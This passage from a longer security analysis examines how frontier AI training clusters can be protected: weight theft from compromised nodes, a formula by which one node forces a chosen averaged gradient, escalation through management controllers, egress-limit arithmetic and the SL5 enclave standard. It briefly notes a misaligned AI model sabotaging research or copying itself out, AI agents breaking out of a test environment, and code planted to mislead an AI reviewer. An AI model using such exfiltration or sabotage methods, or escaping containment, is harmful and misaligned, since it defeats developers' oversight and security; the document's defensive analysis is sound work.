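Another way is a pipeline. The engineers cut the model's layers into consecutive stages and assign each stage to a different node. A node passes its intermediate results to the next stage and keeps its weights to itself. With 16 stages, each node holds

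2,000 gigabytes / 16 = 125 gigabytes

and never receives the rest. The engineers can also split each stage over several nodes that exchange results instead of weights, which makes each share smaller still.

| Division of the job | Weights stored on one node | Weights one node sees in a step | Fewest nodes a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared among 1,000 nodes and gathered layer by layer | 2 GB | 2 TB | 1 |
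| 16 pipeline stages, one node each | 125 GB | 125 GB | 16 |
| 16 stages, each split over 8 nodes without gathering | about 16 GB | about 16 GB | 128 |

A thief on a node that gathers the weights could copy them one layer per training step. If the model has 100 layers of equal size, each layer takes 20 gigabytes. At 20 seconds per step, the full copy would take about 33 minutes. The layers would come from slightly different moments in the training, but the copy would probably still work well because the weights change little from one step to the next, especially late in a run.

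The full model is harder to steal from the pipeline, because each node holds only one stage and the model cannot run with a stage missing. In practice, a large cluster runs many copies of the pipeline side by side, say 64 copies of 16 stages on 1,024 nodes. An attacker who can choose targets needs 16 nodes, one from each stage. An attacker who compromises nodes at random will often get the same stage twice, and will need somewhat over 50 nodes on average to cover every stage.

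Compromising one node therefore compromises the whole of some clusters but not others, even when their hardware is identical. If every node gathers all the weights, a single compromised node receives them during normal work, and even a perfect check on each connection would allow every transfer. Guo and Tomlinson's claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised therefore needs qualifying.

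Splitting the model across nodes doesn't protect it if a compromised node can read whole checkpoints, because the thief can then copy the model from storage. In every case, the thief still has to get 2 terabytes out of the building, and an egress limit can make that very slow.

### How one member can corrupt the shared result

Sabotage requires much less than theft. Training combines gradients by adding them up, and a sum depends on every number in it. Suppose that *p* members contribute gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₚ and the program applies their average. If member 1 wants the average to be some value *t* of its own choosing, it sends

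*p* × *t* − (*g*₂ + *g*₃ + … + *g*ₚ)

in place of its real gradient. The other contributions cancel and the average is exactly *t*.

One compromised member can reverse the update to a weight, even in a large job. Suppose 1,000 members share a job and 999 of them send a gradient of 0.01 for a certain weight. If the last one sends −20, the sum is 9.99 − 20 = −10.01 and the average is about −0.01, so the weight moves in the opposite direction.

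To use the formula, an attacker must know the sum of the other members' gradients, and ring all-reduce reveals part of it. Each chunk of the gradient finishes its first trip round the ring at a different member. That member receives the sum of the other members' values and adds its own last, so an attacker in that position can set the chunk's total exactly. For the other chunks, the attacker sees only part of the sum but can still shift the total by any amount.

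Tampering is easier for the operator to detect on the second trip than on the first. On the second trip, the members only pass finished totals along, so if one of them alters a total, the members after it receive a different number from those before it. Their copies of the model then diverge, which a routine comparison would reveal. A change on the first trip produces the same wrong total everywhere, so the copies still match and comparing them doesn't expose the change.

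Training programs often limit the size of the combined gradient, which stops one enormous value from ruining the model in a single step. But the limit only shrinks the gradient and doesn't change its direction, which a large false contribution will already have determined. A better defence is to examine the contributions separately and discard those far from the rest. Ring all-reduce prevents this because it gets its speed from sending running totals, so no member receives the separate contributions to compare. Sending every gradient to every member would make the comparison possible, but it would also create the network traffic that the ring was meant to avoid.

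A patient saboteur would avoid sending outlier gradients. The simplest method may be to leave the arithmetic alone and feed the node different training text, so that its gradients are correct for the wrong data. An ordinary-sized contribution from one node in a thousand has a weak effect, and implanting a chosen behaviour this way is surely harder than spoiling a run. But these small effects could accumulate over the many thousands of steps in a run.

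Accidental errors make such an attacker somewhat harder to detect. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed its factory tests returns wrong results without an error message. They recommend screening the hardware, checking results in software and keeping redundant data. The operator of a large cluster therefore has to expect a few nodes to compute wrongly, and may replace a sabotaged machine as faulty without suspecting an attack.

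Dividing the model across nodes can make theft difficult, but it gives little protection against sabotage from a single node. A pipeline node holds only 125 gigabytes of weights, but every result that passes through its copy of the pipeline depends on what it computes. Where each node stores a share of the weights and sends it to the others, an attacker could edit the share on one node, and the other nodes would compute with the altered weights.

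### Routes from one node to the rest

The most obvious route to other nodes is the fabric. A node in a training job has open connections to its partners and keys to regions of their memory, which it needs for collective operations. An attacker who controls the node can immediately read and falsify training data in those regions. To run programs on a partner, the attacker also needs a flaw in the software that handles the data, or some other way in. Logins may provide one, because an attacker who takes over a user's account can log in to any other node that the account can. The scheduler is an even quicker route if it accepts jobs from a node, as the Ray attacks showed.

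Storage is the next target. In principle, each node needs to read only its own part of a checkpoint, but nodes fail constantly, and a spare may have to take over any part of the job at short notice. The easy solution is to let every node read the whole checkpoint, but then an attacker who compromises any one node can steal the whole model. An operator can avoid this by granting a spare its access rights only when it replaces a failed node, though this adds another system that must work during every recovery.

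A compromised node can also give an attacker access to other jobs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that when two tenants share an accelerator, or use it one after the other, some of the first tenant's data may remain in its memory. They also cite research in which an attacker altered a model by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells on a GPU until stored values changed. Altered firmware survives a reinstallation of the operating system and even a new disk, so an attacker who changes it during one job is still on the node when the scheduler assigns it to another. Replacing the firmware may not remove the attacker either. Moore recalls iLOBleed, malware discovered in 2021 on HPE's controllers, which faked the installation of updates and stayed in place.

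The route through the management plane is the most serious, because it leads to everything else. Moore's material suggests the following sequence:

1. The attacker gains root privileges on one node's operating system.
2. From there the attacker contacts the node's own management controller over a link inside the machine. On many models the controller grants administrator rights to any request that comes this way and asks for no password.
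3. The controller is also connected to the management network, along with the controllers of other nodes.
4. If those share a flaw or a password, the attacker takes them over one after another.
5. Each controller gives access to the server it manages.

The node itself bridges the compute and management networks, so this attack never uses the fabric or passes through the gateway that guards the management zone. An operator who has carefully separated the two networks may still have thousands of connections between them, one on every motherboard. On some servers the controller even shares a network port with the host, so only the rules written for the host's traffic apply.

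The sequence will not work everywhere. Most of Moore's 123 findings require a valid credential, and only four of the attack chains, on software from three manufacturers, work without one. The team confirmed live code execution on physical servers, but tested only nine, covering five models from two manufacturers. Operators can also break the sequence by disabling the internal link and putting each controller on its own network segment. Moore says companies that rent out whole servers already disable the link for this reason. It is harder to know whether AI developers do the same in their own clusters.

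Besides controllers, the management plane includes a provisioning server that distributes system images to the nodes. Anyone who alters an image there controls every node that boots from it. FAI therefore calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier", meaning a compromise there can cascade across the cluster.

FAI's study examined where the assumptions behind widely used security standards, including NIST's general catalogue of controls and ISO/IEC 27001, fail in a data centre that has one owner and only trains frontier models. It found that many of the controls still apply. One weak point is their reliance on dividing a network into segments and inspecting the traffic between them, which is much less useful on the fabric.

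FAI recommends putting the management plane in the most sensitive class of network, restricting access to the controllers, and treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems. It suggests starting with NIST's high-impact controls, which are stricter than the moderate set in the supercomputer overlay. These measures concentrate protection on the few systems that can affect all the nodes, and an operator can adopt them without deciding whether the nodes should trust each other.

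According to the study, an operator who suspects an intrusion also has to weigh containment against lost computing time. Stopping a run on 100,000 accelerators for several days is very expensive, and the evidence may be no more than an odd log entry on one node. FAI advises planning for intruders who stay a long time. Bath's experience supports this advice. An intruder was on a 3,000-core machine at the university for more than a week, and the university learned of the attack from another centre.

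### Identical machines and shared flaws

A simple calculation seems to prove that a large cluster must assume a breach. Let a cluster have 10,000 nodes, and let each have an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of being compromised during a training run. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If each node independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised, a 1,000-node cluster would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one compromised node. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an assumption, but in a large enough cluster a compromise becomes likely even when the risk to each node is negligible.

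The assumption of independence is weak because the nodes of a training cluster are deliberately alike. They run the same system image, drivers and firmware, because one slow or odd machine delays all the others and because nobody can administer 10,000 different configurations. A flaw in one node is therefore normally present in all of them. Passwords and keys may be identical too. Moore found controllers whose manufacturer had built a single encryption key into the firmware, so anyone who extracts the key from one unit can use it on every other unit with that firmware.

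At the opposite extreme, the only danger is a single flaw shared by every node. Each node still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised, but they are all compromised together or not at all. The chance of any compromise is now 0.01% instead of 63%, but a compromise affects all 10,000 nodes instead of one or two. The expected number of compromised nodes is exactly one in both cases, so the average doesn't show this difference.

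Real clusters presumably face both kinds of risk. If a shared flaw adds a 2% chance of compromising every node, the chance of at least one compromise barely rises, from 63% to 64%, but the chance of losing every node rises from practically zero to 2%. This matters particularly for a model split into 16 stages. With 625 nodes per stage, the probability that independent compromises hit all 16 stages during the same run is about 3 in 100 billion billion. A shared flaw would hit all 16 at once, so splitting the model protects it well against scattered compromises but very little against a common one.

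Correlation weakens the per-node argument in two ways. First, the 63% figure no longer follows from the number of nodes alone, so the opening premise must rest on attackers' capability and the record of incidents. Second, an exploit that works on one node will usually work on the next, including against a check that runs in the same vulnerable software. A check still helps if it keeps the attacker from reaching the next node's vulnerable component at all, or if it runs on separate hardware with different code. Attestation has a similar limit, because a node running approved but flawed software will still pass.

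The size of the loss counts more heavily against the enclave position. If the machines inside trust each other, one flaw that an attacker can reach from any node gives the attacker access to the whole cluster, and nothing slows the attacker down while the operator decides what to do. Supporters' best answer is that the same exploit would have defeated the internal checks, so leaving them out sacrifices little protection. This is convincing for a flaw in the shared operating system that the attacker can exploit over the training connections. It is much less convincing for stolen passwords, excessive storage rights or an open scheduler, where the attacker needs no exploit and simply denying the request would have stopped the attack. Attackers used these routes in the 2020 intrusions and the Ray attacks.

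An operator could make nodes less likely to share flaws by running different software on them, but training depends on nodes running at the same speed, and each variant needs its own testing and updates. Faster patching is more realistic, though it also conflicts with long jobs. Davenport reports that emptying a supercomputer of running work can take a week or more, and that Bath updated its machine only once a year. Until the update, every node has the same known flaws. The update then goes to every node, so an attacker who has tampered with it reaches them all when the operator installs it.

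## How an enclave boundary is enforced, and where it fails

An operator has to let many things through an enclave's boundary. People, training data and code, including software updates, go in, while health readings, model outputs and occasionally checkpoints come out. No single control suits them all. For example, an operator can require a signature for every program, but a signature reveals very little about a trillion words of web text.

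| What crosses | Direction | Usual controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Both | Gateway with strong authentication, second person's approval, guarded doors | Two people can collude, or the second can approve without looking |
| Code and updates | In | Review, testing and signing; nothing else may run | Harmful code that passes review gets a valid signature |
| Training data | In | Staging area with screening, one-way link | Screening misses well-made poisoned data |
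| Telemetry (logs and health readings) | Out | Summaries, egress limit | The volume grows with the number of nodes |
| Checkpoints | Rarely out | Storage rules, encrypted media | One copy is the whole model |
| Model outputs | Out | Content filters, egress limit | Outputs can be harmful, or help a rival imitate the model |

### Controls on people, code and data

People usually enter through a gateway, where the operator can also require a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to model weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a colleague's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore not enough to reach the weights through this route. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 adds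 that the company rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, which is meant to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own machines.

Two-person approval works for occasional human requests, but a training job reads weights too often for a person to approve each read. Some accounts therefore have standing access, and an attacker who takes over one of them needs no approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights.

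Under the strictest rule for code, a machine runs only programs on an approved list. Anthropic applies such a list to employees' devices. It also requires cryptographically signed changes and extra reviews for its most important code repositories, and uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. This makes the reviewing model part of the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may put passages in their code to mislead an AI reviewer.

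Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen it for poisoned training examples and other hostile content, and people review all or a sample of what is flagged and quarantined. The operator records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan old data with a better one. But they concede in the draft that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Screening of training data is therefore probably the weakest of the inbound controls, and an AI developer needs to bring in a great deal of that data.

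Hardware can also make a link one-way, for example with an optical fibre that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. For imports, this eliminates the acknowledgements that an ordinary network connection sends back, in which an attacker could hide data. If an operator imports 60 terabytes of text in packets of 1,500 bytes, and the receiving machine acknowledges every second packet with a 64-byte reply, the replies add up to about 1.3 terabytes of outgoing traffic. For telemetry, the operator can point the link outwards, which keeps commands from coming in but does not prevent theft, so the operator must also limit the volume of data sent out.

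### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An egress limit uses the model's size against the thief. The time needed to send the weights out is

time = *S* / (*c* × *r*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and *r* is the outbound rate. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples amounts to 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, it leaves in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 200 days. A thief can shorten this by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually costs some quality but leaves a useful model. The compressed copy takes 50 days.

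| Outbound limit | Full model, 2 TB | Compressed model, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 5 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 50 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |

Ten gigabytes a day averages 0.9 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the 1-gigabit line's capacity. To keep even a copy compressed to 500 gigabytes from leaving within a year, an operator must limit total outbound traffic to about 1.4 gigabytes a day.

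The table assumes that the thief can use the whole allowance. If legitimate work takes up 8 of the 10 gigabytes, only 2 remain, and the compressed copy takes 250 days. A thief who uses more will crowd out normal traffic, which somebody should notice. But the limits of separate sites add up. If a developer keeps the model at four sites with 10 gigabytes a day each, an attacker at all four can send a different quarter from each and finish in 12.5 days. The operator therefore needs to set one limit that covers all copies.

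A thief who copies the weights out slowly also needs a fixed version to copy from, because the weights change at every training step and pieces collected weeks apart from a running job may not fit together. The thief must either keep returning to one old checkpoint or hide a half-terabyte copy in the cluster. An operator can make both harder by deleting old checkpoints promptly and tracking its storage.

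The delay is useful mainly if somebody finds the intruder in the meantime. The intruder at the University of Bath had roughly ten days before detection, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would have let out 100 gigabytes, a fifth of the compressed model. Delay also makes the stolen model less valuable, but slowly. RAND estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a model stolen over 50 days would still be worth having, because a rival who trained an equally good model after 50 days would need 86% of the original computing power. After 200 days, the rival would need about 55%.

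### How much a lab needs to send out

Whether a limit of 10 gigabytes a day is practical depends on the enclave's legitimate traffic. Few figures are public, so the estimates below assume round numbers, including four bytes of text per token.

| Outbound flow | Assumption | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Training progress | 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes every 20 seconds | 17 megabytes |
| Text for staff | 1,000 people, a million tokens each | 4 gigabytes |
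| Raw health readings | 1 kilobyte per second from each of 10,000 nodes | 864 gigabytes |
| Output of AI researchers | 100,000 copies of a model, 50 tokens per second each | 1.7 terabytes |
| Public chat service | A trillion tokens | 4 terabytes |

Under these assumptions, a cluster that only trains a model could work within the limit. Its operator would have to analyse the health readings inside the enclave and send out only summaries and alarms, because the raw readings are 86 times the limit. The operator could not back up checkpoints to a distant site over the network.

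A public service would not fit within a tight egress limit, and a limit of 4 terabytes a day would let the full model out in 12 hours. A developer that sells access to its model must therefore run copies somewhere with a looser limit, and a thief would presumably target those copies instead. An egress limit on the training cluster protects a model most before release, or if the developer keeps it to itself.

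Automated research is the harder case, because the AI researchers may produce almost as much data in a day as the model's weights contain. Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit assumes a model much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that an operator needs other controls if this is untrue. To reduce the traffic, they suggest stripping the model's reasoning from answers before sending them out, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. If such measures removed 99% of the 1.7 terabytes, 17 gigabytes a day would remain. That is still above 10 gigabytes, but at that rate it would take about a month to copy out a compressed model. The draft sets no numerical limit and leaves each operator to choose one according to its model's size and the attackers it expects.

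### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 new security controls, including preliminary egress limits. It called the limits more experimental than the other controls, most of which followed established practice at other companies. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much else. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying report gives the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

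The company found that limiting outbound traffic also helped it detect attacks, because its staff first had to find out what was leaving and why. This seems plausible for any large cluster. An operator that has never measured its outbound traffic cannot tell whether a limit of 10 gigabytes a day is far more than the cluster needs or too little for it to function.

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the limits as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also had technical rules that stopped anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. In August it reported that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that staff must justify each exception. The same programme made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, which is a per-node measure, so Anthropic evidently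 saw the two approaches as compatible.

Anthropic's position on fully isolated networks changed during 2026. In May, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows people's work, and it planned to put inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety plans, shows that the original design included "green lines", a few limited remote connections into the isolated network.

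Anthropic says it designed these controls against criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to the weights. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and insiders who can obtain access to systems that process weights. In February it wrote that defending against such attackers needs more investment than it had made so far. Its egress limits are therefore evidence that a working AI developer can operate with some form of cap, but much weaker evidence that a boundary can hold against a capable state.

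### The SL5 standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses that stronger attacker. The term "Security Level 5" comes from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND mapped 38 ways to attack an AI developer, estimated how feasible each was, and defined five levels of security. The levels cover attackers from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated states. The institute, which hosts the task force behind the draft, says current best practice falls short of level 5.

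The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Later versions are meant to add the many ordinary controls that level 5 also needs. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

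Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is a state's top-priority operation, comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with up to $1 billion and access their state has built up over decades. They also assume the developer is close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes a nearly closed enclave more affordable. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the enclave as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specific to that threat.

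The Weight Enclaves sit inside the developer's larger air-gapped research network, which may connect several buildings. Each connection between buildings has at least two encryption devices in series at each end, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Researchers and AI models can try out new code in this outer network, but not in the enclaves. Each enclave is confined to one facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

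Hardware enforces the outbound limit on each Weight Enclave. The limit is supposed to hold even if every detector misses the theft and the attacker controls the software inside, because the device can physically send only so many bits. This is its main advantage over monitoring. The operator still has to protect and test the device. NIST's underlying control, which the draft adopts, requires the operator to test it regularly by trying to get data out.

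The buildings follow US intelligence rules for rooms that hold classified material. Only people with the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. An interlocking double door prevents anyone from following a colleague in. No wireless devices, cameras or microphones are allowed. Racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Without it, an attacker might read data from stray signals, or a model might deliberately send signals out.

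Such a boundary might seem to make checks inside unnecessary. Yet the draft's controls on communications and hardware also protect the weights from the enclave's own machines:

- Accelerators encrypt everything they send each other over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink, and detect changes to it.
- Data stays encrypted all the way from its origin to the accelerator. The accelerator shuts the host processor out of the relevant memory before it decrypts anything, and encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.
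- The accelerator controls this separation itself, and the host cannot override it even with full privileges.
- Each accelerator keeps its keys in a secure component that the host cannot read.
- It runs only signed code, down to the small programs that perform individual operations.

These rules are useful mainly because some machines in the enclave may not be trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may control a node's operating system despite the air gap, the guards and the signed code. They therefore draw the trust boundary around the chip, rather than around the building or each node.

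A developer can begin to cap outbound traffic with existing equipment, but manufacturers must add the accelerator features before they finish a chip's design. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a protected region of the host processor, and manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Even when code is signed, an attacker who controls the host might run approved operations in an unapproved order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues mention research that addresses this by having the accelerator's firmware verify the order. They leave open whether that is practical for real training jobs and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

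### What a boundary cannot stop

An egress limit protects large files such as model weights, but it doesn't stop small secrets from leaking. An encryption key is a few dozen bytes, and a description of a new training method might take up 20 kilobytes, which would take a fifth of a second to send under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. RAND points out that such insights can also leak through conversations or visible screens. The limit also doesn't prevent imitation, because 10 gigabytes holds about 2.5 billion tokens of model output, which may be enough to help a rival train a model on the answers. An enclave supporter can accept all this and still argue that the finished weights deserve the strongest protection, because a thief who has them can use the model immediately.

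A compromised node, or poisoned text that has passed every check at the boundary, can sabotage training without sending any traffic out. The best argument for the enclave is that an air gap prevents remote control, so the saboteur has to plan everything in advance and gets no report on whether it worked. That is a serious handicap, but a developer keeps importing fresh data, and someone who can influence that data can send new instructions in it. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It should reveal whether someone swapped or altered a model after training, but it can't reveal a fault introduced during training, because the faulty weights become the official ones.

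A boundary around the weights also does not prevent people from misusing the model where it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They could reach that model for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, so a perfect egress limit would have made no difference. A Weight Enclave limited to internal users would have excluded these contractors, but employees and AI agents could still send requests, and someone could misuse their accounts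 in the same way.

Content filters are a partial remedy, and they work only while they are turned on. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously failed to notice. A hardware limit on data volume can also fail unnoticed, but it is easier to test because an engineer only needs to try to exceed it.

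An implant that arrives in a chip or network card is inside the boundary from the first day. The SL5 draft proposes vetting suppliers, physically inspecting hardware and testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance. Sampling is good at catching a fault that affects a whole production batch, but it is likely to miss a few altered units. If 10 of 10,000 accelerators contain an implant and the operator examines 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the ten is about 10%, and the test might still miss the implant. If the enclave keeps an implant from contacting its owner, the implant is much less useful for theft, but a timer could still trigger it to damage a training run.

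Theft on physical media bypasses the egress limit. Someone who carries a 2-terabyte drive out of the building in an hour moves data at an average of 4.4 gigabits per second. The limit increases this risk, because it forces the developer to put large legitimate transfers on drives, and guards get used to seeing them leave. Encryption makes a stolen drive worthless without the key, and the draft's two-person rules are meant to ensure that nobody can get both alone. Those rules would not stop two colluding insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help.

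These limits would remain even if the boundary worked as designed, but real boundaries also contain mistakes. Nevo lists incorrect configuration, extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places, and alternative ways to log in as means of bypassing a security system altogether, and also lists digital access to air-gapped networks. The break-ins by AI agents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a contractor's test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment, when it needed several. It now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape under supervision.

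These incidents show that the people responsible for a boundary can believe it is closed when it is open. They don't show how often a training cluster's boundary would fail, because a test environment is smaller and changes more often. An enclave supporter might fairly answer that the remedy is a better boundary, with default blocking and regular tests, and that checks at each node would not have stopped the contractors' key or a poisoned dataset either. But if the boundary is the only barrier and it is misconfigured, nothing else keeps an intruder from the weights, and the operator may not find out until an outsider reports it.

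## What checks on each node can and cannot stop

If an intruder gets through the cluster's boundary unnoticed, what they can do next depends on the checks inside it. These range from the certificate a node presents when it joins the cluster to the protected memory in which it computes.

### Node certificates

An operator can give each new node in the cluster a private key and a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to the node's name. To join, the node presents its certificate, and the admitting service replies with a random number, which the node signs with its private key. The service checks the signature and the certificate, then admits or refuses the node.

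Requiring each node to prove that it holds its private key stops an intruder who plugs a strange machine into a switch or imitates a real node's network address, but it doesn't stop someone who has the key. If the key is in an ordinary file, an attacker with root privileges can copy it and impersonate the node from another machine. A security chip on the motherboard can instead hold the key and sign on request without ever releasing it. The attacker then has to work through the compromised node, and can get valid signatures from it only until the operator disconnects it.

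Enrolment is a weak point. Before a node has a certificate, the operator must confirm its identity another way, for example by comparing a key built into the chip with the manufacturer's delivery record. A server that someone altered in transit passes this comparison because it is still the machine the operator ordered.

### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot is meant to reveal such alterations. As the node starts, each piece of software computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next piece before running it, and passes the hash to a register in the security chip. The chip never simply overwrites the register. It computes

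new value = hash(old value, measurement)

so the final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they ran. Software that starts later cannot restore an earlier value. For attestation, a verifier sends the node a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. The verifier compares that value with the one that approved software would produce. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

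An operator can use the result of a check to decide what a node may access, as well as whether to admit it. For example, the operator might let a node with outdated firmware download its updates but withhold the key that decrypts checkpoints.

Attestation detects an altered boot loader, an unapproved operating system or firmware with a known flaw. It also detects some implants that survive a reinstallation, provided the measurement covers the component that holds them. But a measurement of the host's start-up may miss all the firmware on the management controller, network cards, disks and accelerators.

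A compromised node can also pass the check by forwarding the verifier's random number to a healthy machine and returning that machine's answer as its own. The operator can prevent this by tying each attestation key to one node's certificate and to the connection in use, so that each node's answer counts only for that node.

### Fabric partitions

Once admitted, a node rarely needs to reach the whole fabric. InfiniBand lets an operator divide the fabric into partitions. The subnet manager, which configures the fabric, gives each port a list of partition keys. A partition key is a 16-bit label, not a cryptographic key. Fifteen bits give the partition's number, and one bit marks full or limited membership. Every packet carries a label, and the receiving card drops packets whose label is not on its list. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other, so an operator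 can make a storage server a full member and its many clients limited members.

Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI clusters and supercomputers, uses job numbers for a similar purpose. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), an overview by the standard's designers, explains that each packet carries a 24-bit job number. The receiving endpoint, roughly equivalent to a network card, looks up the number in a table that leads only to that job's processes. According to SemiAnalysis, a trusted service creates and ends the jobs, and endpoints can interact only if they share a job number.

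Partitions can make each job a separate enclave. They keep a compromised program from reaching another job, but they do not affect traffic within its own.

These checks also depend on the job number being genuine. Hoefler and colleagues say that a trusted entity must assign it and that encryption is needed to prevent tampering on the network. In the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification, the trusted entity includes part of the endpoint and the host's kernel driver, and the threat model excludes a compromise of either. An intruder with root privileges normally controls the kernel driver, so the guarantee does not cover the case that most concerns supporters of per-node checks.

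### RDMA memory keys

When an application registers a region of memory for RDMA, it chooses whether remote machines may read it, write to it or both. The network card issues a key for the region, and the application passes the key to its partners. When a request arrives, the receiving card checks the key, the address and the permission. A node that holds the key to a neighbour's gradient buffer cannot use it to read the neighbour's weights, as long as the weights are in a different region. Registering an accelerator's whole memory as a single region removes this protection.

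Memory keys are a weak defence against guessing. InfiniBand's keys have 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so an attacker who could try 10 million a second would run through them all in about seven minutes. In practice a wrong guess usually breaks the connection, which greatly slows the search, but a driver that issued keys in a predictable order would make the search much shorter. On an unencrypted network, an attacker who can capture packets doesn't need to guess. Every packet of a remote write in Ultra Ethernet carries the job number, the memory key and the address, so that packets can arrive in any order, and one captured packet would reveal all three.

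Even a perfectly random key can't stop misuse by a node that was given it. Each node receives its partners' keys when the job starts, so an intruder who takes over a node can use those keys to write false gradients into the buffers they give access to.

### Link encryption

The sending card encrypts a packet with a secret key and adds an authentication tag that only someone with the key can compute. The receiving card checks the tag and drops the packet if the tag is wrong. A person who taps a cable therefore cannot read the traffic, and cannot change a memory key or a job number in transit without detection.

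The number of devices the operator still has to trust depends on where the encryption ends. MACsec, a standard for Ethernet links, protects one hop at a time. Each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, so the operator has to trust every device on the path. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* therefore treats MACsec as one layer among several. Ultra Ethernet encrypts traffic from endpoint to endpoint, and switches can read only what they need to deliver it.

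A hostile switch can still do harm by delaying or dropping packets. Ultra Ethernet leaves congestion marks unauthenticated because switches have to add them to packets. A forged mark cannot corrupt data, but it can slow down a node and therefore the whole job. The specification puts this kind of disruption out of scope. It also requires an endpoint to drop all of a group's traffic once too many packets have failed authentication, so an outsider who could inject enough forged packets might stop a job without breaking the encryption.

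### Group keys and pairwise keys

If every node in a job uses the same key, a correct authentication tag proves only that the sender holds that key, so in a 10,000-node job any node could have produced it. Shared-key encryption keeps outsiders off the fabric, but the job is still one trust enclave, with its boundary enforced by cryptography instead of firewalls.

Pairwise keys do identify the sender, because only two machines hold each key. The difficulty is their number. With *n* endpoints there are

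*n* × (*n* − 1)/2

pairs, which comes to 49,995,000 for 10,000 endpoints. Each node would have to store 9,999 keys. At 32 bytes per key this is only 320 kilobytes, but a card that receives 4-kilobyte packets at 400 gigabits per second has about 80 nanoseconds to find the right key for each one, and the memory fast enough for this is scarce.

The figure of 50 million pairwise keys assumes that every endpoint communicates with every other. A ring all-reduce connects only neighbours, so a ring of 10,000 nodes needs 10,000 keys. Real jobs combine several patterns, and some models require every member of a large group to exchange data with all the others. An operator should therefore count the connections a job opens before ruling out pairwise keys.

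Ultra Ethernet's designers chose group keys. A management service gives one shared key to a set of endpoints called a secure domain, which may cover one job or several. The specification states that there is no security-level isolation between processes within a domain. heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* puts it more simply: each member trusts all the others. The key can serve in three ways:

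- In direct mode, the members encrypt packets with the shared key itself.
- In cluster mode, the sender's card derives a key from the shared key and the sender's identifier. The receiving card derives the same key when the packet arrives.
- In client-server mode, each client holds only a key derived for it, and the server can derive the keys of all its clients.

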